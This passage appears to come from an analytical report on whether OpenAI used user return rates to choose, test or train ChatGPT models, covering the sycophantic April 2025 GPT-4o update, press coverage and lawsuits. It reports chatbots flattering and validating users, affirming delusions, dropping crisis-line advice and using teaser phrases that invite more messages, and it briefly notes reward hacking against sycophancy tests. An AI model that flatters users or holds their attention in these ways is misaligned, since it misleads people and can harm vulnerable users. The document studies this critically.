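A company might require a gain and release a new version only if it raises the return rate. It might set a "no worse than" limit, which blocks a version only if the rate falls by more than a certain margin. Or it might have no fixed rule and let managers weigh the return rate against everything else each time. The table compares the rules that can be put into numbers, assuming that candidates' return rates form a bell curve centered on the current version's rate and that staff can measure them without error.

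| Rule | Candidates that pass | Average lead over the current version, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Release the best of five | 20% | 1.16 |
| Require a gain of any size | 50% | 0.80 |
| Allow a fall of up to one standard deviation | 84% | 0.29 |
| Allow a fall of up to two standard deviations | 98% | 0.06 |

Requiring a gain raises engagement about 70 percent as much as choosing the best of five does, and the effect repeats with every update. A loose limit on losses has almost no such effect, and may even let the return rate fall. Ten updates that each lowered the rate by half a point would all pass a half-point limit, but together they would lower it by five points. A critic who knows only that a company had an "engagement gate" therefore can't tell whether the company was driving engagement up or only guarding against a collapse.

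A "no worse than" limit also requires a large enough test. Staff sometimes pass a version because they found no significant fall, which is a much weaker standard. With 10,000 users per group, they would miss a real fall of one percentage point in the return rate about 70 percent of the time. To show that a version with no real effect stays within a half-point limit, they would need about 157,000 users per group.

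Meta's paper describes conditions that models had to meet before release. Nie and colleagues report that, before the launch in July 2024, successive versions met "launch thresholds" for engagement and for how well the chatbot stuck to its assigned character. Every model also had to pass automated safety evaluations and a review by red-teamers, people who try to provoke harmful behaviour. The role of engagement after launch is less clear. The paper counts version 12 among the eight deployed models, although its engagement breadth hardly changed and its engagement depth fell. Either engagement was no longer a strict condition for release by then, or the count includes versions that reached only a test group.

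### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

OpenAI was choosing versions of GPT-4o by their results with users well before the sycophantic update. In August 2024, its *Model Release Notes* announced a version that ChatGPT users tended to prefer, according to "experiment results and qualitative feedback". The company added that it would have liked to explain exactly how the new responses differed but did not yet have a good way to measure and describe such changes.

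OpenAI had also become more interested in how often users returned. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, report that the company hired an audience measurement firm in early 2023 to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Nick Turley, who became head of ChatGPT in 2025, told them that the tracking was controversial because colleagues used to judging research demonstrations did not see why usage mattered. By April 2025, when Turley was overseeing the next update to GPT-4o, the share of people who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure.

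Engineers made many candidates for that update, each in a slightly different way. They wanted to improve science, coding and vaguer qualities such as intuition, and had also been working on ChatGPT's memory. They picked the handful that did best on tests of intelligence and safety, then tried those on some of ChatGPT's users. A version that staff came to call HH stood out. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

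HH then went to Model Behavior, the team in charge of ChatGPT's tone, for what the company calls a vibe check. A member of the team told the reporters that HH had felt off because it did too much to keep the conversation going and to validate the user. Three employees said that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI went ahead with HH anyway.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. OpenAI's release note mentioned better memory and problem-solving, and "subtle changes" that made the model "more proactive and better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes". This wording may be a kinder description of the eagerness that had bothered the Model Behavior team, although neither OpenAI nor the reporters make the connection.

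Users began complaining immediately. One jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The previous version, GG, dated from late March and had a similar fault. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that this included GG. They report that OpenAI did not roll back past GG because it wanted to keep GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. An A/B test normally compares a candidate with the version in service. If the control group in HH's test had GG, the test could have measured only how much more HH flattered users than GG did. A chatbot can therefore become steadily more flattering over several updates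 without any single test showing a large change.

A version could do well in testing and badly in public partly because a test measures an average, which can be high even if the version exasperates a minority of users. The complaints came, as the reporters put it, from OpenAI's most vocal users. Time may also have mattered, since Kirk and colleagues found that the appeal of a warm chatbot faded over four weeks of conversations. OpenAI's own explanation was that its A/B tests lacked the right signals to show sycophancy in enough detail.

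### Where the accounts agree and differ

OpenAI published its account a week after the release, and the New York Times investigation appeared in November. The two largely agree. The live test went well, but experienced testers had misgivings, and the company gave more weight to the test. Its launch process had no evaluation for sycophancy. Both accounts also attribute the sycophancy partly to the weight that training gave to users' approval. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) concluded that the company's biggest miss was letting evaluations and A/B tests overrule the testers' vibe checks, but he relied on OpenAI's post, so his conclusion isn't independent evidence.

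OpenAI and the employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries gave conflicting accounts of whether anyone had identified sycophancy before the launch. OpenAI wrote that it "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing, though some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and some said the model felt slightly off. The employees described a Slack channel devoted to the subject. Both accounts could be literally true if the discussion never became a formal finding, and OpenAI acknowledged that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". The difference affects how one judges the decision, because overriding a vague unease is an understandable mistake, but if the team responsible for tone had already named the problem, managers took a risk they had been warned about.

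Only the reporters say that HH brought more people back. In its post, OpenAI lists "usage patterns" among its usual A/B metrics but does not say which patterns or how HH performed on them. It attributes the launch to "the positive signals from the users who tried out the model", which could mean approval, return visits or both.

The accounts also describe the decision differently. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a choice among several finalists, while OpenAI describes a choice between launching a single update and holding it back. These may be two stages of the same process, in which OpenAI used the live test to pick HH and then met to decide whether to release it. If so, the return rate could have influenced either stage or both.

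Finally, OpenAI described the restored version as having "more balanced responses" but did not say that it was also sycophantic. Someone who read only the post would think the rollback had largely solved the problem.

### What the return rate did for HH

The evidence is consistent with OpenAI having used the return rate as a selection criterion. Staff measured it and considered it important, and the version they chose, HH, did well on it. But HH also won on preference, so OpenAI would have picked the same version if it had gone by preference alone. If another finalist had won on daily return, OpenAI's choice between the two would have shown which measure counted for more.

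There is less evidence that the return rate was a gate. Neither account mentions a minimum return rate that HH had to reach, or what would have happened if fewer people had come back. OpenAI describes a final decision between good test results and testers' impressions, which sounds as if managers weighed the evidence case by case. The vibe check was not a gate, at least in practice, since the team's objections did not stop the release.

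Neither account says that return visits were a reward in training. The live test could only help to choose a flattering version over others. If all the finalists had been trained with the new reward for thumbs-up, they may all have been sycophantic to some degree, and releasing a different one might have caused much the same trouble. Neither account describes how the other finalists behaved.

The episode doesn't show that flattery brings people back, either. HH differed from its predecessor in memory, problem-solving and style. People may have returned because ChatGPT remembered their earlier conversations, despite the compliments. To find out, OpenAI would have needed to test versions that differed only in how much they flattered.

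### Launch reviews since May 2025

In its post of 2 May, OpenAI promised to change how it approves updates. Until then, its blocking evaluations had mostly concerned direct harms by malicious users, and it had used its tests for problems such as hallucination and deception more to track progress than to stop a launch. It said reviewers would now formally treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a release, based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even if the A/B results looked good. Under this rule, Model Behavior's objection to HH could have outweighed the preference and return figures.

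OpenAI also promised to add sycophancy evaluations to the launch process, give hands-on testing more weight and improve its A/B tests. It said it might invite volunteers to try some versions before launch, and that it would include known limitations when announcing updates, even minor ones.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report released with the model in August, includes a section on sycophancy. On a fixed set of test conversations, where lower scores are better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's main model scored 0.052. In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies were less common than with GPT-4o, by 69 percent among free users and 75 percent among paying users. The live tests therefore measured a fault as well as the model's popularity, which they had not done in April.

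OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal when it trained GPT-5. That probably explains much of the improvement, but it makes a good result on a similar offline test less reassuring, because the model may have learned to score well without becoming less sycophantic (reward hacking). The figures from real conversations are better evidence, as long as the scoring method did not miss the same kinds of sycophancy. The section does not give a level of sycophancy that would have stopped the release, so it shows that OpenAI measured the problem but not that the release depended on the result.

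For an update to GPT-5 that October, OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts and created new sets of test conversations. It published results comparing the update with the August version.

OpenAI has kept its promise to announce known limitations less consistently. Its note on a voice update in June 2025 included a section with that title, which warned of occasional drops in audio quality. Its notes on updates to ChatGPT's default model in March and May 2026 describe improvements but have no such section. In the 16 March note, OpenAI said it was reducing "teaser-style phrasing" such as "You'll never believe…", which invites another message, in GPT-5.3 Instant, a model it had introduced less than two weeks earlier. The note doesn't explain how the model came to use such phrases or whether reviewers had noticed them before the launch.

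Outsiders can't easily tell whether OpenAI has ever used its new power to block an update over personality, because a version that fails review normally stays inside the company and gets no release note. Withdrawals after release are easier to see. In June 2025, OpenAI pulled a version of its o4-mini model that had been out for less than a week, because automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags. OpenAI was responding to problems in live use, so outsiders can learn little from this case about the review before release.

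OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment evaluations that the model had to pass before staff could use it internally. The company introduced them because of the model's hacking ability and its capacity to act on its own, and they have no apparent connection with engagement.

For ChatGPT's everyday models, OpenAI still seems to weigh conflicting results case by case. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an update that August, reports that the new Sol model did significantly worse than its predecessor in simulated conversations about self-harm, with the share of replies that broke OpenAI's rules rising from 3.3 to 9.9 percent. These conversations are deliberately difficult and don't represent normal use. OpenAI released the model, explaining that live experiments had shown no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance,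 and that it would keep monitoring and look into the discrepancy. The card has no section on sycophancy, though OpenAI may have tested for it without publishing the results.

As with HH, one kind of test had given the company a warning, but the results from live users were good, and the company relied on those. This time, though, the live experiment had tested for the harm itself as well as for signs that people liked the model. How reassuring that is depends on the experiment's size, because conversations about self-harm are a small fraction of ChatGPT's traffic and a modest test might include too few of them to reveal even a large increase.

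## What leaks and press reports can establish

The only public information about how often HH's users came back is one sentence in the New York Times. Hill and Valentino-DeVries wrote that users preferred HH's responses and "were more likely to come back to it daily, according to four employees". Some outlets that summarized the investigation turned this test result into a statement about what OpenAI had built ChatGPT to do.

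### From a test result to a headline

The claim came from internal OpenAI figures. An A/B test produces a return rate for each group, a margin of error, the dates of the test and a record of which version the control group used. The newspaper reported only the direction of the difference, that HH's users were "more likely" to come back the next day. That would be accurate whether 50.2 percent or 60 percent of them had returned, against 50 percent of the control group.

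Reporters remove more detail, often for good reasons. To protect people who fear for their jobs, they leave out job titles, which would have been a reader's best clue to what each person could have seen. They also simplify for a general audience. Hill and Valentino-DeVries described OpenAI as having "turned a dial" that raised usage. The phrase refers to a series of updates, but it could mean that OpenAI changed the weight on a reward, chose between finished versions, or did both.

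Summarizing a long investigation in a few hundred words requires cuts, and attributions and qualifications are the easiest things to lose. Statements that were paragraphs apart end up side by side, and joining them with "because" or "to" turns them into an explanation. A headline is shorter still, so it may state a motive and leave out the uncertainty about it.

The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* and ProPakistani's *OpenAI Knew ChatGPT Was Dangerously Sycophantic* summarize the Times investigation and show where the changes happened.

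| Hill and Valentino-DeVries | Summary | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Users preferred HH's responses and were likelier to return daily, according to four employees | HH became the favourite "because users returned more frequently" (The Decoder) | The preference and the four employees disappeared |
| The return rate was "an important measuring stick" | Return rates were "the key success metrics" (The Decoder) | One important measure became the main one |
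| OpenAI turned a dial "that made usage go up" | OpenAI turned a dial "to drive these numbers" (The Decoder) | An effect became a purpose |
| No equivalent sentence | OpenAI "optimized the chatbot specifically to boost interaction rates" (The Decoder) | A test result became a training objective |
| "Performance metrics won out over vibes" | OpenAI kept the sycophancy "to Keep Users Hooked" (ProPakistani) | A decision about one release became a lasting motive |

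The claim changes most in the fourth row. The Decoder introduced its sentence with "According to the report", but the Times reporters had given a different account of the training. They wrote that teams at OpenAI examined HH and found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. In the Times article, user approval was used in training and return visits were measured in testing. The Decoder's summary replaced approval with return visits as the training objective, and it described them as "interaction rates", which could mean messages or minutes as easily as next-day visits.

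The Decoder's sentence is defensible if "optimized" includes picking the version with the best return rate. But few readers will take it that way, because optimizing a chatbot for something ordinarily means building it to do that thing.

ProPakistani also worked from the Times article, so it did not get its errors from The Decoder. It said A/B testing had shown that people were more likely to return "when the chatbot behaved this way", but the test compared whole versions, which differed in much besides flattery. Its headline makes a stronger claim. OpenAI withdrew HH within days, and according to the Times it kept the earlier version, GG, for its technical gains. The Times also reported that OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress, so it is hard to say how much the company knew about the danger. Altman and other leaders had received strange emails from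 users in March, which is some evidence that they were warned but not that they decided to keep people hooked.

### Judging anonymous sources

How much four employees' accounts can establish depends on what their jobs allowed them to see. Product managers, analysts and engineers may all have access to the results of an A/B test. Far fewer people need to know which rewards a training run used and how much weight each had. An employee in sales might say in good faith that the company "trained it for engagement" after hearing a colleague say so.

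Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that one critic of HH was on the Model Behavior team, so readers know that this person's job was to judge ChatGPT's tone. They say only that the four people who described the test result were employees. Not knowing their roles is a modest weakness in a claim about a test, but it would be a serious one in a claim about rewards. Schechner and colleagues make the more technical claim that OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on users' choices between answers, and they cite people involved in training the model.

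Named sources need the same scrutiny as anonymous ones. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told the Times that "training chatbots to engage with people and keep them coming back presented risks". In the article, her remark is part of an account of arguments in 2020 and 2021 about Replika, another company's companion app, which ran on OpenAI's technology before ChatGPT existed. Krueger was well placed to say that staff had foreseen the harm, but her remark is not evidence about how OpenAI trained GPT-4o in 2025, even though it looks out of context like confirmation that the company rewarded return visits.

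Several sources are better evidence than one only if they learned the information independently. Suppose each of four people has a one-in-five chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all four are wrong is 0.2⁴, or about one in 600. If all four are repeating the same colleague's summary of the test, the chance is still one in five. The Times does not report how its four sources learned about HH's return rate.

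It would also help to know what the four sources stood to gain. Some of the more than 40 people interviewed spoke with OpenAI's approval, while others asked for anonymity because they feared losing their jobs. Agreement between the two groups would be stronger evidence than agreement within either, because an executive defending the product and an engineer worried about it are unlikely to slant a story the same way. The article doesn't indicate which group the four were in.

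When outlets repeat another outlet's claim, they add no new sources. The Decoder and ProPakistani both rely on the people who spoke to the Times, and a legal complaint that quotes a press report depends on that report's sources. Multiple reports of the same claim need to be traced back to their original sources before they are treated as corroboration.

It also matters whether a reporter read a document or heard about it. Altman's "code red" memo of December 2025 reached the public both ways. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) relied on descriptions from people familiar with the matter and reported that Altman had not specified exactly which fixes should come first. According to Android Authority's *New ChatGPT features on hold as Gemini chips away at OpenAI's lead* (2025), the Wall Street Journal and The Information had reviewed the memo itself.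 The Journal could therefore quote the phrase "better use of user signals". Such jargon is often the most useful part of a document for a question about training, but a person summarizing the memo from memory might have left it out.

### The "super assistant" paper

Critics who want documentary evidence rather than testimony often cite "ChatGPT: H1 2025 Strategy", an OpenAI planning paper. OpenAI wrote it in late 2024 as a plan for "the first half of next year".

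The paper became public through the US Justice Department's antitrust case against Google. Lawyers obtained it in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when they can demand relevant documents, and a copy with many passages blacked out entered the court record. The Verge reported on it first, and Digitpatrox's *ChatGPT’s goal is to be a ‘super assistant’* reproduces that article.

The Decoder later called the paper "leaked", as did the headline of BGR's *Leaked Document Reveals ChatGPT's Plans To Build A 'Super-Assistant'*, although BGR's text describes it as a court filing. The difference affects how to read the paper, because a leaker chooses a document to make a point, and outsiders may doubt that it is genuine. This paper's origin is known, but lawyers chose it for a dispute about internet search, not for what it might reveal about training.

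The court's opinion supports the strategy paper's authenticity. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) cites exhibit RDX0355 in connection with the phrase "one of the fastest-growing products of all time", which also appears in the strategy paper. The exhibit is probably the same document or one that shares the passage. Turley, then ChatGPT's head of product, testified that a super assistant would help with any task a user requested, and gave the example of finding and buying shoes. Law360's *ChatGPT Exec Says Google Data Access Could Aid Rival AI* (2025) reports that he described the idea as aspirational for now.

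Much of the visible text concerns chores. OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to find homes, plan vacations, manage calendars, send emails, and do whatever a "smart, trustworthy, emotionally intelligent person with a computer" could do. In the published extracts, that phrase comes closest to describing how the model should behave, but it includes no metric or training method.

The Decoder's *OpenAI sees human interaction as a competitor to ChatGPT's super assistant ambitions* reports that OpenAI planned two "moats", or lasting advantages over competitors, which it expected to increase daily use. The company was willing to delay making money from the new features. It wanted enough usage in the first half of 2025 to test new sources of revenue in the second half. This is good evidence that usage was a company target, and of the commercial reason for it.

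Redactions hide some of the methods OpenAI meant to use to build the moats. The legible methods include a search index, the ability to take actions on websites, and rules that would let people make ChatGPT the default assistant on their phones. All of these could raise daily use without a reward for return visits. The redacted methods might include such a reward, but the redactions aren't evidence that they do.

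9to5Mac's *Court documents reveal OpenAI is coming for your iPhone* quotes OpenAI as writing that "as we reach less engaged users, we'll need to keep an eye on", with the rest of the sentence blacked out. The missing words could be a return rate, the cost of serving occasional users or the quality of simple answers. Even if they were "daily return rate", the sentence would show only that OpenAI saw a need to monitor that figure, not that it trained the chatbot on it.

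Journalists have filled the gaps in the same redacted document in different ways. The Verge's reporter thought it was clear from the unredacted text that OpenAI regarded hardware as essential to its future. 9to5Mac's writer noted that the document did not specifically mention hardware, then guessed that it was "in there somewhere". They had similar expectations, since OpenAI's plans for a device were already in the news.

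The visible passages also changed as people retold them. OpenAI had listed "interactions with real people" among ChatGPT's competitors in the "broader game", along with search engines and browsers. The Decoder first reported this as a list of competitors. Months later, in its summary of the Times investigation, it turned this remark about the market into a design goal, writing that OpenAI had positioned ChatGPT as an assistant "designed to compete with human interaction". The original may mean only that people ask ChatGPT for help they would otherwise have asked of a friend or a lawyer. A more worrying reading is also possible, because OpenAI wrote elsewhere in the paper that ChatGPT should help people reflect and wind down on solo walks.

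Futurism presented the same paper as a plan for people to rely on ChatGPT, and called the passage about making life easier the "reliance part". It is fair to predict that convenience may lead to reliance, but the word "reliance" comes from Futurism.

Google drew on the document in *DOJ's extreme proposals will hurt consumers and America's tech leadership*, a blog post written as the hearing ended, which cited trial evidence that OpenAI believes "it has what it needs to win". OpenAI had written "We have what we need to win", so Google changed the quoted words but not their meaning. More importantly, the post left out OpenAI's statement in the same document that it needed a search index, which bore directly on whether Google should have to share its data.

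### "Code Orange"

Turley's October 2025 announcement connects usage with the chatbot's behaviour more closely. He told all OpenAI employees that the company was in a "Code Orange" and faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen", according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who cite four employees with access to OpenAI's Slack. They also paraphrase him as writing that the new, safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5 percent by the end of the year.

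The sourcing for this claim is good. Anyone on the staff could read the announcement, so the four sources didn't need a role in training or testing to know what it said, and their reliance on one text doesn't weaken the claim. However, the reporters don't say whether they saw the message themselves, and "safer" is in their paraphrase, so it may not be Turley's word. The Decoder added "emotionally" when it wrote that GPT-5 "wasn't connecting emotionally enough with users", which makes the announcement sound like a request for a more affectionate chatbot.

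OpenAI could meet the target in several ways. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users that autumn. If half of them used it on a typical day, a 5 percent increase would raise daily users from 400 million to 420 million. OpenAI could get there with 840 million weekly users who came as often as before, or with the same 800 million if the share using it on a given day rose from 50 to 52.5 percent. The second way is closer to raising the return rate, but a useful new feature could achieve it without any change to the model's manner.

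Still, Turley raised the complaint about the chatbot and the competitive threat in the same message, and linked it to the usage goal. Managers therefore probably wanted ChatGPT to behave differently partly so that more people would use it each day. Staff could have responded by adding a reward, by favouring the friendlier of two finished versions in an A/B test, or by letting customers choose a personality. Around that time, OpenAI did introduce a choice of personalities, including "candid", "quirky" and "friendly", which a company can offer through the system prompt without retraining the model.

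OpenAI also had a weekly target. Palazzolo and Drew report in *OpenAI's GPT-5 Dip; Why Agents Are Hard to Evaluate* that its leaders had hoped for a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, and they put the later figure at 910 million. The shortfall helps to explain the pressure on staff, but it doesn't show what they changed in response.

### What OpenAI admits and denies

OpenAI's public statements need to be read as carefully as its internal ones. Its fullest public statement is the August 2025 post *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*. The word "optimizing" appears only in the title, so readers have to infer its meaning from sentences about goals, success and attention.

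| What OpenAI wrote | What it admits | What it denies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Our goal isn't to hold your attention" | Nothing | That holding attention is a company target | Rewards, choices between versions and release gates |
| It cares "more" about whether people did what they came for than about time spent or clicks | Nothing definite | That time or clicks are its main measure of success | Whether they have a smaller part in any of the four roles |
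| "We also pay attention to whether you return daily, weekly, or monthly" | That it tracks return visits and takes them as a good sign | Nothing | Whether the return rate has any of the four roles |
| It "changed how we use feedback" | That users' judgements had a role and still have one | Nothing | Whether the change was in training or testing, and how large it was |
| "Often, less time in the product is a sign it worked" | Nothing | That longer use always means success | Everything about return visits |

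The denials are about time and attention, while the admission is about return visits. Someone who opens ChatGPT eight times a day for two minutes each time would be consistent with every sentence in the table. A company could even reward replies that bring people back the next day and still truthfully deny that it tries to prolong conversations. The post neither suggests nor rules out that OpenAI does this.

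Caring "more" about one thing than another also doesn't rule out caring about both. OpenAI announced in the same post that ChatGPT would suggest breaks during long sessions, so the software must measure how long sessions last, at least for that purpose.

In the sentence about feedback, OpenAI also wrote that it was improving how it measured "real-world usefulness over the long term", and not only whether people liked an answer in the moment. This may be a correction after the sycophantic update. But OpenAI had explained a few lines earlier that it regards return visits as a sign of usefulness, so a measure of long-term usefulness might include the return rate. In that case, the company's remedy for relying too much on users' approval would give engagement a larger role. The measure might equally consist of follow-up surveys or checks on whether people finished their tasks.

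OpenAI can be more specific when it chooses. In its post that May about the sycophantic update, it named thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an additional reward signal. That admission is more useful evidence than the company's general assurances in August, because it embarrassed OpenAI and identified the stage of training.

Press coverage made the August post sound more definite than it was. *OpenAI says they are no longer optimizing ChatGPT to keep you chatting*, in Tom's Guide, implies that OpenAI used to do so and had stopped. OpenAI had not admitted to that practice or announced that change. Tom's Guide also quoted OpenAI as writing, "We're not trying to maximize the time you spend with ChatGPT". That would be a plainer denial than any in the post, but the sentence isn't in the text on OpenAI's site. OpenAI may have written it elsewhere, or edited the post. At least the opening paragraphs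 have not changed since 5 August, because they match a bilingual copy of the post that a reader saved that day.

By November, OpenAI's tone had shifted slightly. Hannah Wong, a spokeswoman, repeated to the Times almost word for word that OpenAI pays attention to whether users return because that shows ChatGPT is useful. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that the company described its aim as "healthy engagement", which is closer to admitting a company target than the August wording, where "engagement" does not appear. Without a definition of "healthy", an outsider can't tell which kinds of return visit OpenAI would count as unhealthy or whether it subtracts them from any figure it uses.

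OpenAI has since been open about wanting heavy use. Fidji Simo, who runs much of the company's product business, published *Closing the capability gap between frontier AI and everyday use in 2026* on her own newsletter. It describes plans for a super assistant and for making ChatGPT "indispensable", an ambition much like the one in the strategy paper. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* reports record numbers of daily and weekly users and says that better models lead to wider adoption, which brings in revenue. It describes usage as a source of income and doesn't mention it as a signal for training.

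## What lawsuits and subpoenas can establish

A lawsuit can force a company to hand over records that it would not otherwise publish. OpenAI's strategy paper became public that way, in a case to which OpenAI was not a party. But people usually quote the complaint, which the plaintiff's lawyers normally write before they have seen any of the company's files.

### What a complaint is worth

A complaint sets out what the plaintiff intends to prove. Lawyers need a reasonable basis for their allegations, but they don't have to present evidence yet. If the defendant asks the judge to dismiss the case, the judge generally assumes that the factual allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a legal wrong. A judge's decision to let a claim proceed is therefore not evidence that the allegations are true.

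Complaints usually state how the plaintiff knows what it alleges. In paragraph 8 of the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 June against OpenAI and Sam Altman, Florida claims personal knowledge of the defendants' public statements. It pleads everything else "upon information and belief", meaning that it believes these things without knowing them first-hand. That includes how OpenAI trained ChatGPT, except where OpenAI has described the training publicly.

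The phrase is routine, because few plaintiffs would ever see a company's files if they had to know what was in them before suing. But it means that each allegation about training is only as reliable as its source.

### Florida's argument from outputs

Florida makes its case about engagement mainly in three paragraphs. In paragraph 104, it describes sycophancy as a "feature" designed to draw users into "deeper and deeper conversations", and cites a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations in which ChatGPT said yes about ten times as often as no. In paragraph 107, it alleges that ChatGPT prolongs conversations on purpose because this brings OpenAI more training data and more subscriptions. In paragraph 114, it adds market value as a motive and alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to keep users hooked "by any means". It cites no source in paragraph 107 or 114.

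Even if ChatGPT prolongs conversations and OpenAI profits from long ones, it doesn't follow that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to prolong them. The invented company's inquisitive chatbot also kept conversations going, but it had learned to do this by accident from fine-tuning examples. Long conversations could also reduce OpenAI's profit, because a subscriber on a flat monthly fee who sends more messages uses more computing power without paying more, although they may be more likely to renew.

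Florida's most detailed example is Allan Brooks, who came to believe over weeks of conversation that he had made a mathematical breakthrough. ChatGPT told him he would need a paid subscription to develop the theory, and he bought one immediately. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, examined the logs and found that ChatGPT had agreed with Brooks in 86 percent of their communications and flattered him in 91 percent. These figures are good evidence of how the chatbot behaved with one user, but they don't show whether the flattery came from rewarding thumbs-up feedback, from choosing one version over another, or from the ordinary human ratings used in training.

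Florida had better evidence. It quotes OpenAI's April 2025 admission that GPT-4o had "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI gave the reason in the preceding sentence, saying it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI's later posts about the thumbs-up reward and return visits are also public, so Florida could have pleaded all of this from personal knowledge. Florida uses none of it in its three paragraphs on engagement. These statements would have supported the narrower claim that OpenAI trained on approval and tracked return visits, which OpenAI could hardly have denied.

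### The Model Spec and the Raine family's suit

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. Their *First Amended Complaint*, written by their lawyers at Edelson PC, relies on OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave.

From 2022, OpenAI's guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse requests for several kinds of content, including self-harm. On 8 May 2024, five days before GPT-4o came out, OpenAI replaced them with the Model Spec. On mental health, OpenAI now told the assistant to let people feel heard, encourage them to seek support and offer crisis resources, and not to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, OpenAI left self-harm out of its list of disallowed content and covered it in a section on risky situations, but still forbade ChatGPT to encourage or enable it. Edelson PC alleges that OpenAI made the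 changes to maximize engagement, because refusals interrupted conversations and shortened use.

This is a firmer basis than Florida's because anyone can check the wording and the dates. But how much the rules changed is debatable. The lawyers say that the 2022 guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse any discussion of suicide, but the passage they reproduce defines self-harm content as material that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" it, and a teenager who writes that life feels meaningless is not asking for such material.

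The reason for the change is harder to establish. The Model Spec passages the lawyers quote do not mention usage. OpenAI might have wanted longer conversations, or it might have thought that a flat refusal would leave a person in crisis with nobody to talk to. The lawyers cite clinicians who recommended in 2025 that ChatGPT immediately direct people who express suicidal thoughts to human help. This is a serious criticism of the rule, but it is not evidence of why OpenAI adopted it. If engagement was the reason, then a company target influenced the model through written policy rather than through a reward or an A/B test.

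The lawyers also argue that OpenAI's "engagement optimization is evident" from Adam's conversations, in which ChatGPT repeatedly offered to keep talking. They allege that his use rose from under an hour a day in December 2024 to nearly four hours by March 2025. His use could have risen because the chatbot was trained to hold his attention, or because he turned to it more often as his distress grew.

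Like Florida, they quote OpenAI's admission about "overly supportive" replies. The admission was about an update that OpenAI began releasing on 24 April 2025, after Adam's death on 11 April. The previous version, from late March, had a similar fault that may have affected Adam's final weeks, but the admission does not cover the months before.

One exhibit in the complaint is an October 2025 post in which Altman wrote that ChatGPT should act like a friend for people who want that, "but only if you want it, not because we are usage-maxxing". The lawyers present the post as proof that OpenAI still puts engagement first, although Altman was denying it. His denial concerns the company's motive and doesn't show how it trains or tests models. It also fits poorly with that month's "Code Orange" target for daily users.

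### The Carrier complaint

Kristie Carrier sued in June 2026 over the death of her 24-year-old daughter, Alice. Tech Justice Law's *Complaint*, written with two other firms, alleges that OpenAI "built GPT-4o to maximize engagement" and designed later updates to be "maximally engaging".

For the updates, the lawyers cite release notes in which OpenAI wrote that the November 2024 version produced "more natural, audience-aware, and tailored" writing and the January 2025 version used more emojis. These notes describe changes in style but not their purpose, which the lawyers supply themselves. The lawyers also cite Altman's praise for the film *Her*, in which a man falls in love with an AI system. His praise is some evidence of the kind of product he admired, but it involves no metric.

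The complaint is most informative where it compares ChatGPT's replies over time. When Alice mentioned suicide in March 2024, ChatGPT urged her to contact someone she trusted or a crisis line, and the lawyers accept that it kept responding appropriately for the rest of that year. When she objected to crisis lines in the summer of 2025, GPT-4o agreed with her and stopped recommending them that night. Different versions gave the same person different replies, which suggests that the updates mattered. But Alice's circumstances had also changed, and the later versions could draw on memory of earlier conversations.

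The lawyers allege that the sycophantic update of April 2025 made ChatGPT more servile, and they give a reply from 21 April as an example. OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April, so that reply came from an earlier version unless Alice was in the test group.

| Complaint | Alleged link between engagement and the model | Main sources |
|---|---|---|
| Florida Attorney General | OpenAI designed ChatGPT to prolong conversations for data, subscriptions and market value | Studies of ChatGPT's outputs and press accounts of individual users |
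| Edelson PC | OpenAI changed its rules on self-harm to keep users talking | Published rules and Adam Raine's conversations |
| Tech Justice Law | OpenAI built GPT-4o and its updates to maximize engagement | Release notes, Altman's remarks and Alice Carrier's conversations |

In these allegations, the plaintiffs claim that a company target governed the product's "design". They don't specify whether a usage metric was a reward signal, a selection criterion or a release gate, and they cite no internal record of training or testing. All three complaints do allege that OpenAI cut GPT-4o's safety testing to a week so that it could launch the model a day before a Google event. This allegation concerns a release decision, but the alleged pressure came from a competitor's schedule, not a usage metric.

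### Many suits and few witnesses

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports their allegation that OpenAI made ChatGPT overly agreeable and had it simulate compassion, which encouraged people to trust it and spend more time with it. Florida, the Raines and Carrier have filed similar complaints, bringing the total to eleven, and there are dozens of other private suits, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) in the newsletter Platformer.

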